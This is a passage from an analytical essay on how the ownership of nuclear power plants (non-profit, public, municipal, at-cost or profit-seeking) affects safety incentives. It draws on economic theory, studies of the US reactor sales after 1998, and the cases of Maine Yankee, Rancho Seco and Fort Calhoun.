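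The fall was 9 percentage points smaller at public hospitals than at non-profits, which suggests that public hospitals had cheated less. For-profit hospitals had probably cheated about as much as non-profits, but with sicker patients. After the change, the average score of intensive-care patients rose 6.5 points more at non-profits than at for-profits. For some patients, a score 3 points higher corresponds to a 35 per cent risk of dying within 90 days instead of 25 per cent. Non-profits thus seem to have moved some of their healthier patients ahead of other hospitals' patients, though it is less certain that sicker people lost out overall. A reactor operator devoted to cheap electricity for its members could similarly favour them over its neighbours.

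### Growth, capital and oversight

Managers who cannot take the profit may want a bigger organisation instead. Eggleston cites the economist Newhouse's 1970 theory that non-profit hospitals pursue quantity and prestige as well as quality. In a dangerous industry, this could raise the activity level. If a non-profit with a weight of 0.1 used its surplus to build two more plants like the one in the worked example, its three plants would cause expected harm of $414 million a year, slightly more than the firm causes with one plant, even though each of the non-profit's plants is almost three times as safe.

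Non-profits also find it harder to raise money, because they cannot sell shares and, as Hansmann pointed out, may struggle to borrow. This can leave them with less money for new equipment and less to lose if they cause harm. In the worked example, a non-profit with only $1 billion of assets and no concern for outsiders spends nothing on safety. It would need to give outside harm a weight of about 0.04 to match the firm. But non-profits can build up reserves. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a study which found that Californian non-profit hospitals saved their windfalls from government payments instead of spending them.

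A government can usually raise money more easily than a non-profit or local owner. In the Kleinman Center's *Let’s Talk Government Ownership of Unprofitable Nuclear Power Plants*, Simeone suggests that the federal government consider buying struggling reactors, partly because companies whose shareholders expect dividends cannot wait out a long downturn. Simeone's reasons are cost and national security, not safety, but an owner that can afford several unprofitable years has less need to cut maintenance spending.

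Shareholders and the threat of a takeover keep a company's managers in check, but a non-profit's board rarely answers to anyone outside it, according to Glaeser (2002) in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*. Glaeser argues that non-profits therefore often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, and sees signs that elite staff have taken control in hospitals, museums, universities and the church. He thinks these organisations still do their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they have to compete. But competition gives the neighbours of a nuclear plant little protection, since customers do not leave an electricity supplier because its reactor endangers somebody else.

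Burbano and Ostler add that regulators and campaigners generally watch non-profits less closely than companies. Staff who believe that their organisation does good may also be slower to report its misconduct. Lighter outside scrutiny matters less in nuclear power, where inspectors visit every plant regardless of who owns it, but they also depend on staff to tell them about problems.

### Cost cuts that no contract forbids

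Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compare public and private operators. A government that pays for a prison or a hospital cannot put everything it wants the operator to do into a contract, so a private contractor can lower quality to save money without breaking the contract. Hart and colleagues note that regulation has the same weakness. A safety rule can set how many operators a chemical plant must have on each shift, for instance, but cannot fully describe how alert or experienced they should be.

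Suppose a manager can devise a cost cut that saves 10 and does 8 of harm, and devising it takes effort worth 4. The cut would leave society 2 worse off. A private contractor keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm, so the contractor gains 6 and makes the cut. A public manager needs permission from the government, which takes the harm into account. The manager and the government would share a net saving of only 2, and the manager's half is worth less than the effort, so the manager doesn't devise the cut.

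The same need for permission also discourages public managers from developing useful ideas. Suppose an improvement is worth 10 and takes effort worth 4. A contractor could sell it to the government for 5, half its value, and gain 1. A public manager whom the government could easily replace might get only 2.5, and so would not bother. Hart and colleagues conclude that public operation is better when cost cuts do a lot of harm and either improvements matter little or public managers have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them.

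They think prisons probably fit this description, although their evidence was thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators thought different reporting practices might explain part of the gap. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor saved money by hiring former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The contractor had also given its guards less training than the contract required, and the government had failed to enforce those terms.

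The argument is in some ways stronger for dangerous industries than for prisons. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the money it saves, but in the worked example, the harm from the firm's underspending on safety is more than six times the money saved. Private operators also have a smaller advantage, because they invent improvements to sell them, and usually nobody pays a reactor owner for making the neighbours safer.

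The argument for public ownership works only if the government acts for the people at risk. Hart and colleagues note that corrupt politicians may privatise too much, because privatising lets them extract larger bribes, and that politicians who rely on public employees' votes may privatise too little. Ramseyer's suggestion that elections in Japan reward politicians for taking the same risks as shareholders challenges the argument more directly. A state that cannot enforce a contract on guard training may also train its own guards no better than a contractor would.

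Public operation may also help during an emergency. In Eggleston's model, government employees follow new orders, while a private contractor may refuse to do anything the contract does not require. A non-profit that shares more of the government's aims is more likely to cooperate.

### Owners who live next door

If the people who control the plant bear 30 per cent of the harm that exceeds its assets, they have $33.5 billion at stake. They spend $56.4 million a year on safety, three times as much as the firm, even if they care only about themselves. A town that owned its power station might come close to this if an accident would mainly ruin the town.

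A single rich owner living beside the plant, as E. I. du Pont did, would not spend much more on safety than the firm, because one family suffers only a small part of a large disaster. In the worked example, an owner who considered the danger to the family equivalent to losing $1 billion would spend $22 million a year on safety, compared with the firm's $18.3 million. Living nearby therefore makes a large difference only if many of the people at risk share control, if the owner cares about the neighbours, or if an accident would do most of its damage close by, as in a gunpowder works.

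When harm spreads widely, even a whole town bears little of it. If the wind carried nearly all the contamination elsewhere, leaving the town with 1 per cent of the harm, the town would spend only $21.8 million on safety. It might also choose measures that move the danger elsewhere, such as a taller chimney or a waste pipe that ends downstream. Burbano and Ostler found that non-profit and public hospitals favoured local patients in the liver transplant queue more than for-profit hospitals did, though this result failed one of their two additional statistical checks.

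Local owners may also know the site better. They remember where the river flooded, and hear from workers about a valve that keeps sticking. However, the worst flood may have happened before anyone alive today was born, and a company with twenty plants sees far more near-accidents than a town with one. So local knowledge should help most with recurring faults, while specialists who have worked at many sites may be better at anticipating rare disasters.

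A manager who knows the plant's neighbours has another reason to be careful, because he or she would be ashamed to harm them. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, this kind of non-financial penalty makes non-profits more honest. But many of the neighbours may work at the plant, and they may be angrier about losing a month's wages than about a risk they have lived with for years. Fear of their anger can then discourage a manager from stopping work to check a doubtful weld.

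A town that depends on the plant can also keep it open for too long. Suppose the plant's earnings before safety costs and accident losses fall to $60 million a year. A town that bears 30 per cent of the outside harm faces about $76 million a year in safety spending and expected losses, so it would close the plant. But suppose the plant also brings in wages and taxes that the town cannot replace, as reactors do for some Japanese towns. If these are worth $30 million a year, the town will keep the plant open, because the total benefit of $90 million exceeds the town's costs, even though the plant costs society $116 million a year.

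Customers who own a plant also pay for its safety through their bills. Raising yearly spending from $18.3 million to $56.4 million would cost 200,000 households about $190 each a year. The increase would appear on the next bill, while any accident would probably happen under a later council, so a town can elect people who promise not to spend the money even when it has good reason to spend it.

### Predictions

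These positions lead to different predictions, which researchers can test against records of staffing, training, inspections, pollution and unplanned shutdowns.

| Position | Who has argued it | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits cheat less when buyers cannot judge quality | Hansmann; Glaeser and Shleifer | Non-profits treat customers better in ways that are hard to observe, with a smaller advantage or none in pollution |
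| A non-profit's aims matter more than its legal form | Eggleston | Non-profits differ widely from one another, and some are no safer than firms |
| Non-profits are not generally more trustworthy | *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* | Quality is no better at non-profits when buyers cannot judge it |
| Staff capture weakly supervised non-profits | Glaeser | Surpluses go into pay and working conditions before protection for outsiders |
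| Private operators cut whatever the rules leave vague | Hart and colleagues | After privatisation, costs fall and training or staff quality gets worse, while items that rules specify precisely hold up |
| Profit rewards smooth running | Wilson | Profit-seeking reactor owners have fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| Politicians take the same risks as shareholders | Ramseyer | Publicly owned reactors are no better protected against rare disasters |
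| Local control favours local people | Burbano and Ostler, for hospitals | Local owners prevent more of the harm close to the site, but little of the harm that travels |

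## Did US reactors become less safe under profit-seeking owners?

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every nuclear power reactor in the United States. Over the next nine years, 48 of the 103 reactors passed to companies that sold their electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Others expected them to run the plants better, because an idle reactor earns nothing. Utilities kept the other 55 reactors, so economists could compare the two groups over the same years.

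### What the sales changed

A state commission sets a regulated utility's prices to cover its costs and a return on its investments. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011; final version 2012), Davis and Wolfram explain why this gives a utility little reason to keep its reactors running. If a reactor breaks down, the utility uses more expensive power stations instead, and the commission lets it charge customers for the difference. A commission could refuse but rarely does, because it is hard to tell bad management from bad luck, and no commission wants to seem to be pressing a plant to run when it should shut down.

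A company that sells power at market prices bears the loss itself when its reactors shut down. At a typical wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors loses $120,000 in sales for every hour that both are idle. The company saves little during a shutdown, because fuel costs only about $7 per megawatt-hour and it still has to pay the staff.

The contrast between the two systems was only partial. At the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were already under some kind of incentive scheme. From 1988, for example, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and output rose substantially.

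The sellers were mostly investor-owned utilities, though New York's public Power Authority sold two reactors. At least 20 of the 48 reactors stayed within the same corporate group. In August 2000, for example, the New Jersey utility Public Service Electric and Gas transferred three reactors to its sister company, PSEG Power. Shareholders were entitled to the profit before and after such a transfer. Researchers can therefore use the sales to study what happens when an owner gains or loses more from a plant's performance, but can learn almost nothing from them about whether a non-profit would have run the reactors more safely.

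Buyers had little chance to pick only the reactors that were easiest to improve, because states usually decided whether reactors would be sold, as part of reforming their whole electricity industry. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors were sold or none were. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) found no sign that a reactor's reliability before 1996 predicted whether its owner would later sell it. The sold and unsold reactors were similar in average age and size, but half of the sold reactors were in the Northeast, while two-thirds of the others were in the South.

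### Output rose

Davis and Wolfram followed the monthly output of all 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009, measured as a percentage of each reactor's design capacity. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that the sales raised output by 10.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14. This came to about 42 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth some $2.5 billion. Most of the gain came from running the sold reactors for about two more weeks each year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) later reproduced the finding that output rose.

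Part of the gain may have come from the size of the new owners. Before the sales, most reactors belonged to companies that ran only two or three, while by 2009 the three largest companies ran about a third of US nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can employ its own refuelling specialists and apply what it learns at one plant to the others. When Davis and Wolfram accounted for the number of reactors per operator, the estimated effect of a sale fell to 7.8 points.

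The sold reactors also started from an unusually low point. Ten American reactors stood idle for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. Some of those seven would probably have recovered under any owner. Leaving out all ten reduces the estimated gain to 8.2 points, so recovery from these shutdowns explains only a small part of the gain.

The new owners may also have cut staff more deeply than utilities did. At the six sold plants with comparable figures, average employment fell by 18 per cent between the late 1990s and 2002, against about 6.5 per cent at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few for a firm conclusion, but Hart and colleagues would expect a private operator to save money this way where rules are vague. The rise in output suggests that the remaining staff could run the plants well from day to day, but it doesn't show whether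 there were enough of them to handle a serious emergency.

### Did safety improve too?

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied safety using the same sales and method, and controlled for differences in technology and size. Her main measure was the number of initiating events. She also studied fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses.

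All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were running for more of the year (a higher "activity level" in the economic model) and so had more opportunity to malfunction.

In her summary of the work, Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare, but says they held up under several versions of the analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, Hausman (2011) concluded more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved.

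Davis and Wolfram's figures for automatic shutdowns show how large the uncertainty can be. In an automatic shutdown, a safety system rapidly inserts control rods into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction. There were 831 between 1999 and 2009, or about three per reactor every four years. The sales reduced them by an estimated 30 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 65 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent. The data therefore make a large increase unlikely but are compatible with no change.

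A simple plot of the same data shows shutdowns becoming steadily rarer in both groups, with little sign that the sold reactors did better. The daily records begin in 1999, when the sales began, so they include little data from before the sales for comparison.

Some of Hausman's other measures could improve without any change in the risk of an accident. Workers receive much of their radiation dose while refuelling and repairing a reactor, so shorter shutdowns alone can reduce the dose. Enforcement actions depend on what inspectors look for and how strictly they respond. Still, all four measures would be unlikely to improve together if the new owners were neglecting their plants.

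Hausman's explanation is that market prices made breakdowns more expensive for owners, who then improved management and maintenance. This fits the rise in output, and Wilson made the same argument for running plants smoothly. But it remains a hypothesis, since she infers better maintenance from the results. Larger fleets could also have improved safety, as they seem to have improved output.

### A dispute over two years of data

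In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same volume of the journal.

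The claim that the sales made reactors safer is weaker because the effect appears only when 2008 and 2009 are included. Utilities had transferred 36 of the 48 reactors by the end of 2002, so better management should have begun to reduce malfunctions well before 2008. Maintenance may take years to reduce malfunctions, and 12 reactors changed status only between 2004 and 2007, but an effect that depends on two particular years could easily be chance.

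Lei and Tsai's criticism does not support the fear that reactors became less safe either, because a smaller improvement is not a decline. The evidence supports fairly confident rejection of the idea that the sales caused a large rise in ordinary malfunctions, but it is much less certain that they reduced them.

### Reactors in other countries

If selling at market prices makes owners run reactors better, it should do so in other countries too. Benson tested this with monthly data on 552 reactors around the world from 1970 to 2017. The study measures reliability, the share of its maximum output that a reactor was able to supply, and does not measure safety directly.

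In the United States and Canada, privately owned reactors were about 7 percentage points more reliable when their owners sold electricity in a competitive market and had no grid business. In other countries, Benson found modest gains or none, and partial reforms may have reduced reliability.

Britain opened its electricity market earlier and more fully than the United States did, but between 2009 and 2018 its reactors could supply only 75 per cent of their maximum output, compared with 91 per cent in the United States. British reactors lost 13 per cent of their potential output to unplanned problems for which plant managers were responsible, while American reactors lost only 2 per cent. Most British reactors use a gas-cooled design that is rare elsewhere, so the market is not necessarily to blame. Still, the comparison suggests that market prices alone are not enough to make reactors run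 well. American owners also had large fleets, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations kept watch on them.

Benson calls these results preliminary. Governments did not choose at random which reactors to expose to competition, and another statistical method meant to account for this seemed to give smaller effects, possibly none. Benson did not report those figures in full because the code might have contained errors.

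A review of American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power found no widespread safety lapses caused by deregulation, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Long-term safety improved in the airlines and railways after deregulation. However, those industries have frequent accidents to count and learn from, while nuclear power does not.

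### Cost-cutting at Millstone

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut is the best-known American case of cost-cutting that went wrong. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, was a price-regulated company with shareholders. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal describe about a decade of cost-cutting at the plant that ended in 1996, when all three reactors were idle and the federal regulator would not let them restart until the company had dealt with its safety problems.

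The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had become stricter shortly before this. President Clinton had appointed a new chair, Shirley Jackson, in 1995, and Davis and Wolfram report that inspectors then found dozens of problems at several reactors. In March 1996 *Time* magazine put nuclear safety on its cover, and a Senate investigation followed. One of Millstone's reactors never reopened. Northeast Utilities had restarted the other two by January 2000 and sold them to Dominion in March 2001.

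In studies of the sales, Millstone's long shutdown counts as poor performance before the sale. This makes the years under Dominion look better by comparison, even though the old owner had already restarted the reactors. Davis and Wolfram's data leave out the Millstone reactor that closed permanently, because they include only reactors still operating in 2000.

Millstone shows that managers seeking profit can run down a nuclear plant, but Hausman's results suggest that most of the companies that took over reactors did not. To see how both can be true, suppose that the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor can save $10 million by postponing maintenance, but that this raises the chance of the regulator closing the reactor for a year by 3 percentage points. If the reactor normally runs 90 per cent of the time and sells at $60 per megawatt-hour, a year's closure would cost about $418 million after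 the saving on fuel. The added risk then has an expected cost of about $12.5 million, which is more than the $10 million saved, so a company selling at market prices does better to carry out the maintenance.

If a regulated utility could pass 90 per cent of the loss on to its customers, it would risk only about $1.3 million of its own money. If it could also keep the $10 million until the state next reviews its prices, it would be better off postponing the work. For market sellers, the result of the same calculation depends on their circumstances.

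| Owner's situation | Expected loss from postponing maintenance ($ million) | Cheaper choice for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Market seller, electricity at $60 | 12.5 | Do the work |
| Regulated utility, customers pay 90% of the loss | 1.3 | Postpone |
| Market seller, electricity at $30 | 5.4 | Postpone |
| Market seller, reactor due to close for good in six months | 6.3 | Postpone |
| Market seller, regulator half as likely to close the reactor | 6.3 | Postpone |

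The utility in this example is an extreme case. Regulators sometimes make shareholders pay, as they did at Three Mile Island, and a utility's managers may misjudge the risk. But the example shows that price regulation does not remove the temptation to cut maintenance, and can even strengthen it if the company keeps the savings and customers pay for the breakdowns.

Cost-cutting can also take years to cause visible trouble. At Millstone it took about a decade, and Davis and Wolfram's data end in 2009, about a decade after the first sales. If some new owners were slowly running down their plants, the worst effects might have come later. There is no sign of this in the output figures, since the sold reactors did better than the others in every year from 2003 to 2009.

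An average can also hide one very dangerous plant. Suppose that each of the 48 reactors had a 1 in 50,000 chance of a severe accident each year before the sales. Afterwards, 47 of them become twice as safe, but the last one deteriorates until its chance is 1 in 1,000. The average number of malfunctions may well have fallen, yet the chance of a severe accident somewhere in the group has risen by about half, from roughly 1 in 1,040 a year to 1 in 680. A national average also wouldn't show the risk to people living near a plant like Millstone.

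### Disasters and plants near closure

Hausman accepts that the most important risk, a catastrophe, cannot be measured directly. Her conclusion depends on plants with fewer malfunctions, fires and penalties also being less likely to have a disaster. This is plausible for disasters that begin with a worn valve or a badly trained operator, but less so for those that begin with a flood, as at Fukushima.

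She also warns that her findings may not apply to a plant that is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect and may leave some repairs undone. In the example above, an owner with six months left would save money by postponing maintenance. So would an owner facing low electricity prices, which are also a common reason for closing a plant. The studies of the sales could hardly test this, because no American reactor closed between 1998 and 2011. For most of that time the sold reactors were very profitable to run, since electricity from coal and gas cost much more to produce, so evidence from those years is a poor guide to how the same companies would treat an old plant that was losing money.

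### A regulator that can close plants

Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. Some faults stop a reactor by themselves, but others, such as a missing backup pump or an out-of-date safety analysis, may cost the owner nothing until an inspector finds them. The threat of closure makes these faults a financial risk. Hausman says her result might no longer hold if safety regulation were weaker.

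American nuclear regulation is changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules (Executive Order 14300), and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

The commission's proposals followed in 2026. A 553-page plan would change how it licenses reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September the commission proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules, which would apply to existing plants as well as new ones (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The commission says it wants to remove outdated requirements, allow more flexibility and concentrate on the most important risks.

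Two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, questioned the commission about this in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They counted 27 rulemakings under the order and revisions to 71 guidance documents. The commission had also reorganised itself and revised its Reactor Oversight Process, the system it uses to inspect and rate operating plants. Murray and Kaptur support more efficient regulation, but doubt that the commission has adequately assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety. They also asked whether it had postponed or narrowed any inspections to make time for the work.

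None of these accounts mentions any change to the commission's power to close a plant. But an owner's incentive depends on how likely the commission is to find a problem and act on it. In the example above, halving that likelihood makes postponing maintenance the cheaper choice, even though the commission's legal powers stay the same. The rise in output and the fall in unsafe events came soon after strict inspections contributed to shutdowns of a year or more at several plants, so buyers knew what neglect could cost them. Owners who expect a more lenient commission may behave differently.

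The reforms could also leave safety unchanged, or improve it, if the commission drops rules that prevent little harm and its inspectors spend the time on more serious dangers. But the effect will be hard to measure. In July 2026 the commission proposed replacing the requirement that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. It also proposed letting plants average some workers' doses over several years and changing what plants must monitor and report. Worker doses were one of Hausman's four measures. Another was enforcement actions, which depend on which rules the commission enforces. A fall in either figure after the reforms could therefore result from looser rules, even if the plants were no safer.

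## How safely have governments, cities and at-cost companies run reactors?

The reactor sales are weak evidence of how safely an owner that keeps no profit would run a plant. The best American evidence is a rougher comparison made shortly before the sales. In October 1996 inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported serious weaknesses at Maine Yankee, a plant whose owner kept no earnings. The commissioners then asked their staff whether other plants with similar owners had similar problems. The NRC's senior manager replied in *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (Callan 1997), which sorted 108 reactors into five groups by who owned and ran them.

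### The regulator's comparison

The NRC regularly rated each plant's operations and maintenance on a scale from 1, the best, to 3, the lowest acceptable. Callan averaged these ratings over five to seven rounds for most reactors. He also counted how often each reactor appeared on three lists that the NRC's senior managers drew up. One list named superior performers. The close-watch list named plants that could run but needed extra attention from inspectors, and the shutdown list named plants that had to stay shut until the commission approved a restart.

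| Who owned and ran the reactors | Reactors | Operations rating | Maintenance rating | Close-watch listings per reactor | Shutdown listings per reactor | Superior listings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-plant company owned by several utilities, like Maine Yankee | 3 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| An operating company that did not own the plant | 15 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
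| Several owners, with one investor-owned utility in charge | 37 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A single investor-owned utility | 44 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A government or municipal body | 9 | 1.95 | 2.11 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |

The nine government and municipal reactors had the worst averages on both ratings and both watch lists, and none ever made the superior list. Their ratings were about a third of a grade worse than those of plants that a single investor-owned utility owned and ran.

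The 31 shutdown listings are weaker evidence against public reactors than they appear, because they all belong to four reactors of one owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies electricity in the south-eastern United States. A reactor that stayed shut gained another listing each time the managers met, so Browns Ferry 3, idle from 1985 to 1995, has 17. TVA does not explain the public reactors' poor ratings, however, since the others average 2.02 for operations and 2.07 for maintenance.

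The size of the owners does not explain the ratings either. An owner with a single reactor has less experience to draw on. Three of the public owners ran only one reactor, and their reactors averaged 1.96 for operations and 2.07 for maintenance. Five companies in the single-utility group also ran only one, and theirs averaged 1.67 and 1.72.

The public reactors' absence from the superior list is weaker evidence, because only 7 of the 27 sites in the single-utility group ever made that list. If each of the seven public sites had been equally likely to make it, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance that none did.

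Callan did not adjust the ratings for reactors' age, location or size, and only five public bodies owned the nine reactors, so one or two bad managements could make the whole group look worse. The New York Power Authority, a state body, ran two reactors next to investor-owned ones. Its Indian Point 3 did worse than Consolidated Edison's Indian Point 2, scoring 2.20 for operations against 1.33, with eight close-watch listings against none. Its other reactor, FitzPatrick, did slightly better than the neighbouring Nine Mile Point 1. Both scored 2.00 for operations, but FitzPatrick had a better maintenance rating and one fewer listing.

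Plants with the same owner could also differ greatly. Commonwealth Edison, an investor-owned utility in Illinois, owned both Byron and Dresden. Byron's two reactors each made the superior list three times, while Dresden's two reactors each made the close-watch list 14 times.

The public and investor-owned groups barely differed on counted events. Callan compared each reactor with others of similar design on five measures, including rapid shutdowns, safety-system failures and time lost to breakdowns. The public reactors did very slightly better than the single-utility group on four of the five. They did worse on time lost to breakdowns, by 0.11 on a scale where individual reactors ranged from about −1.4 to 1.4.

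The event counts cover only about 18 months of operation, while the ratings go back several years, so the public plants may have improved. Inspectors may also have noticed bad habits that had not yet caused any events. If regulators are more lenient with public bodies, as some evidence from other utilities suggests, the true gap would be larger than the ratings show. But the ratings were not very reliable. Maine Yankee had a perfect 1.00 for operations and 1.50 for maintenance.

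### Shutdowns of a year or more

Long shutdowns are another way to compare owners, because a plant that closes for a year to catch up on safety problems has usually neglected them for much longer. *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) lists 52 such shutdowns at American reactors since 1966. Public bodies owned the reactor in 14 of them, although they ran only about a tenth of the country's reactors.

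TVA had nine of those 14 shutdowns. None of its five reactors ran from August 1985 to May 1988, and Browns Ferry 1 did not restart until 2007. TVA had more reactors than most owners, so a lack of scale cannot explain its record. The other public owners had roughly 6 per cent of the reactors and five of the remaining 43 shutdowns. That is about twice their share, but only two or three more shutdowns than their share would predict, which could easily be chance.

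### Maine Yankee and the pressure to be cheap

Ten New England utilities owned the Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company, which owned and ran a single reactor on the coast of Maine. The utilities took all of its electricity and had to pay its running costs, investments and the eventual cost of dismantling the plant. The company kept no earnings, but it may have made some and paid them out to its owners. It had a $5 million fund for unexpected work, and the owners had to cover anything beyond that from their own budgets.

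NRC's *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (1996) summarises the findings of the 25-member inspection team, which included three representatives of the state. The plant was safe enough to run at its original power level, but the company could not show that it was safe at the roughly 11 per cent higher level that the NRC had since licensed. Staff had not properly tested some safety equipment, and a steam-release valve had been too small for years. The inspectors traced these problems to pressure to contain costs and to a complacent staff who did not ask enough questions.

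Another team that studied the plant's culture earlier that year found that workers believed the plant would survive only if it produced a lot of electricity cheaply, and that they held back safety concerns for fear of retaliation (*An independent Cultural Assessment Team conducted a study at the Maine Yankee*, 1996).

Maine Yankee's chairman, David Flanagan, accepted both of the inspectors' explanations at a public meeting recorded in NRC's *Briefing by Maine Yankee, NRR and Region I* (1997). The plant was a low-cost producer in a region where electricity was expensive, and its managers had concentrated so hard on staying competitive that they fell behind the rest of the industry. Flanagan said that safety spending had always come first, but that line managers had begun to feel that other spending requests were unwelcome. Repairs piled up, and staff worked around faulty equipment.

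Flanagan denied that keeping no earnings had anything to do with it. He pointed out that binding agreements let the company call on its ten owners for money whenever it needed to. The board had just raised the planned 1997 budget of $144 million by $38.5 million, or 27 per cent. This supports his point that the money was available, but it also suggests that the plant had been short of money because nobody wanted to ask for it. A company that sells at cost can have that problem as easily as one that pays dividends. Callan also found no obvious link between Maine Yankee's type of ownership and performance, although he had only three such plants to look at.

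Despite the extra spending, the company announced in May 1997 that it would close the reactor unless it found a buyer, and it decided to close it in August after talks with PECO Energy of Philadelphia failed, according to a committee of the Maine Legislature.

Finland's TVO, which also sells electricity to its owners at cost, has a better operating record. Its two older reactors at Olkiluoto have run more than 90 per cent of the time over their lifetimes. One possible reason is that TVO's owners include paper manufacturers, which have to buy electricity at market prices whenever a reactor stops. Maine Yankee's owners were utilities, which could often pass that cost on to their customers. An at-cost company has no profit of its own to protect, so its incentives depend heavily on what its owners stand to lose. But high output is weak evidence that a reactor is well protected against rare disasters.

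### Plants that belonged to their customers

A city utility ought to have a stronger reason to maintain its reactor than a price-regulated company does. In the postponed-maintenance example, a regulated company could keep the $10 million saved and leave its customers with most of the $12.5 million expected loss. A city utility's customers would receive the saving and bear the whole loss, so the utility should do the work. But postponing it added only 3 per cent to the risk of a closure, so a board that did so would have a 97 per cent chance of showing voters lower bills and no extra closure that year.

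Sacramento's public utility, which has an elected board, owned and ran the Rancho Seco reactor in California. In December 1985 the reactor's control system lost power and the reactor cooled dangerously fast. NRC's *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco* concluded that the utility and the NRC's staff had known about the weaknesses from earlier incidents. Neither had made sure they were corrected, and the investigators wrote that the accident "should have been expected".

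The reactor stayed shut for more than two years. Carl Andognini, who led its recovery, later called it one of the better plants, both mechanically and operationally. By December 1988 the NRC had taken it off its list of troubled plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988). In November 1988 voters had agreed to give the reactor another 18 months, but in June 1989 they voted against keeping it running, by 53.4 to 46.6 per cent. The vote was not binding, but most of the board had promised to respect it, and the shutdown began the next day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*.

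The campaign against the reactor was mostly about money. *Locals force nuclear power plant to close*, by Hutchinson, reported that the reactor had gone through more than 100 unplanned shutdowns since 1974 and had not reached full capacity since its restart. The customers had tolerated the plant while it was badly run. They closed it because its electricity cost too much, after much of the repair work was done. Closing it still removed the risk of an accident during operation, which no improvement in maintenance could have done. The board also voted 5–0 against selling it to a private company that wanted to restart it. One director, a longtime supporter of the plant, doubted that the bidder had the expertise or the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Owners Reject Rancho Seco Bidder* (1989).

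Fort Calhoun, a reactor beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, is a better test of how a public owner prepares for rare disasters. The Omaha Public Power District owned it, and Omaha was less than half an hour away. In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the plant had not put in place all the flood protection specified in its original safety studies. The river surrounded the plant in June 2011, when the reactor was already shut for refuelling. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, workers found problems during the long shutdown that followed. For instance, the owner had sealed the walls around vital cooling pumps but left gaps where cables from an old security system passed through.

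Many of the faults had nothing to do with flooding. Since 1990 nobody had checked whether the pumps that supply fuel to the emergency generators would start automatically. Since 1993 staff had several times reported a fault in the system that shuts down the reactor, but nobody had fixed it. NRC inspectors also missed or tolerated these problems, and between 2002 and 2004 the commission repeatedly returned the plant to its best safety category. So the public owner did not take better precautions where the regulator was lax.

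### Who runs the plant

The Omaha utility then hired Exelon, a profit-seeking company, to manage its reactor from day to day. The 20-year contract, signed in August 2012, left the utility as owner and licence holder, according to Omaha Public Power District's *Integrated Report to Support Restart of Fort Calhoun Station* (2013). The reactor restarted in December 2013. Exelon's management cost $2 million a month, according to Atomic Insights' *Another U.S. Nuclear Plant [Might Have Been] Killed By Competition*, and the utility closed the plant in 2016, when gas and wind power were cheaper.

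Maine Yankee had also turned to an outside operator, Entergy, in early 1997. The NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, asked what would stop Entergy, which was presumably being paid, from bringing back the same pressure to save money. Flanagan replied that the contract would reward Entergy only if the plant ran safely and efficiently, and that Entergy could leave if the owners did not spend enough.

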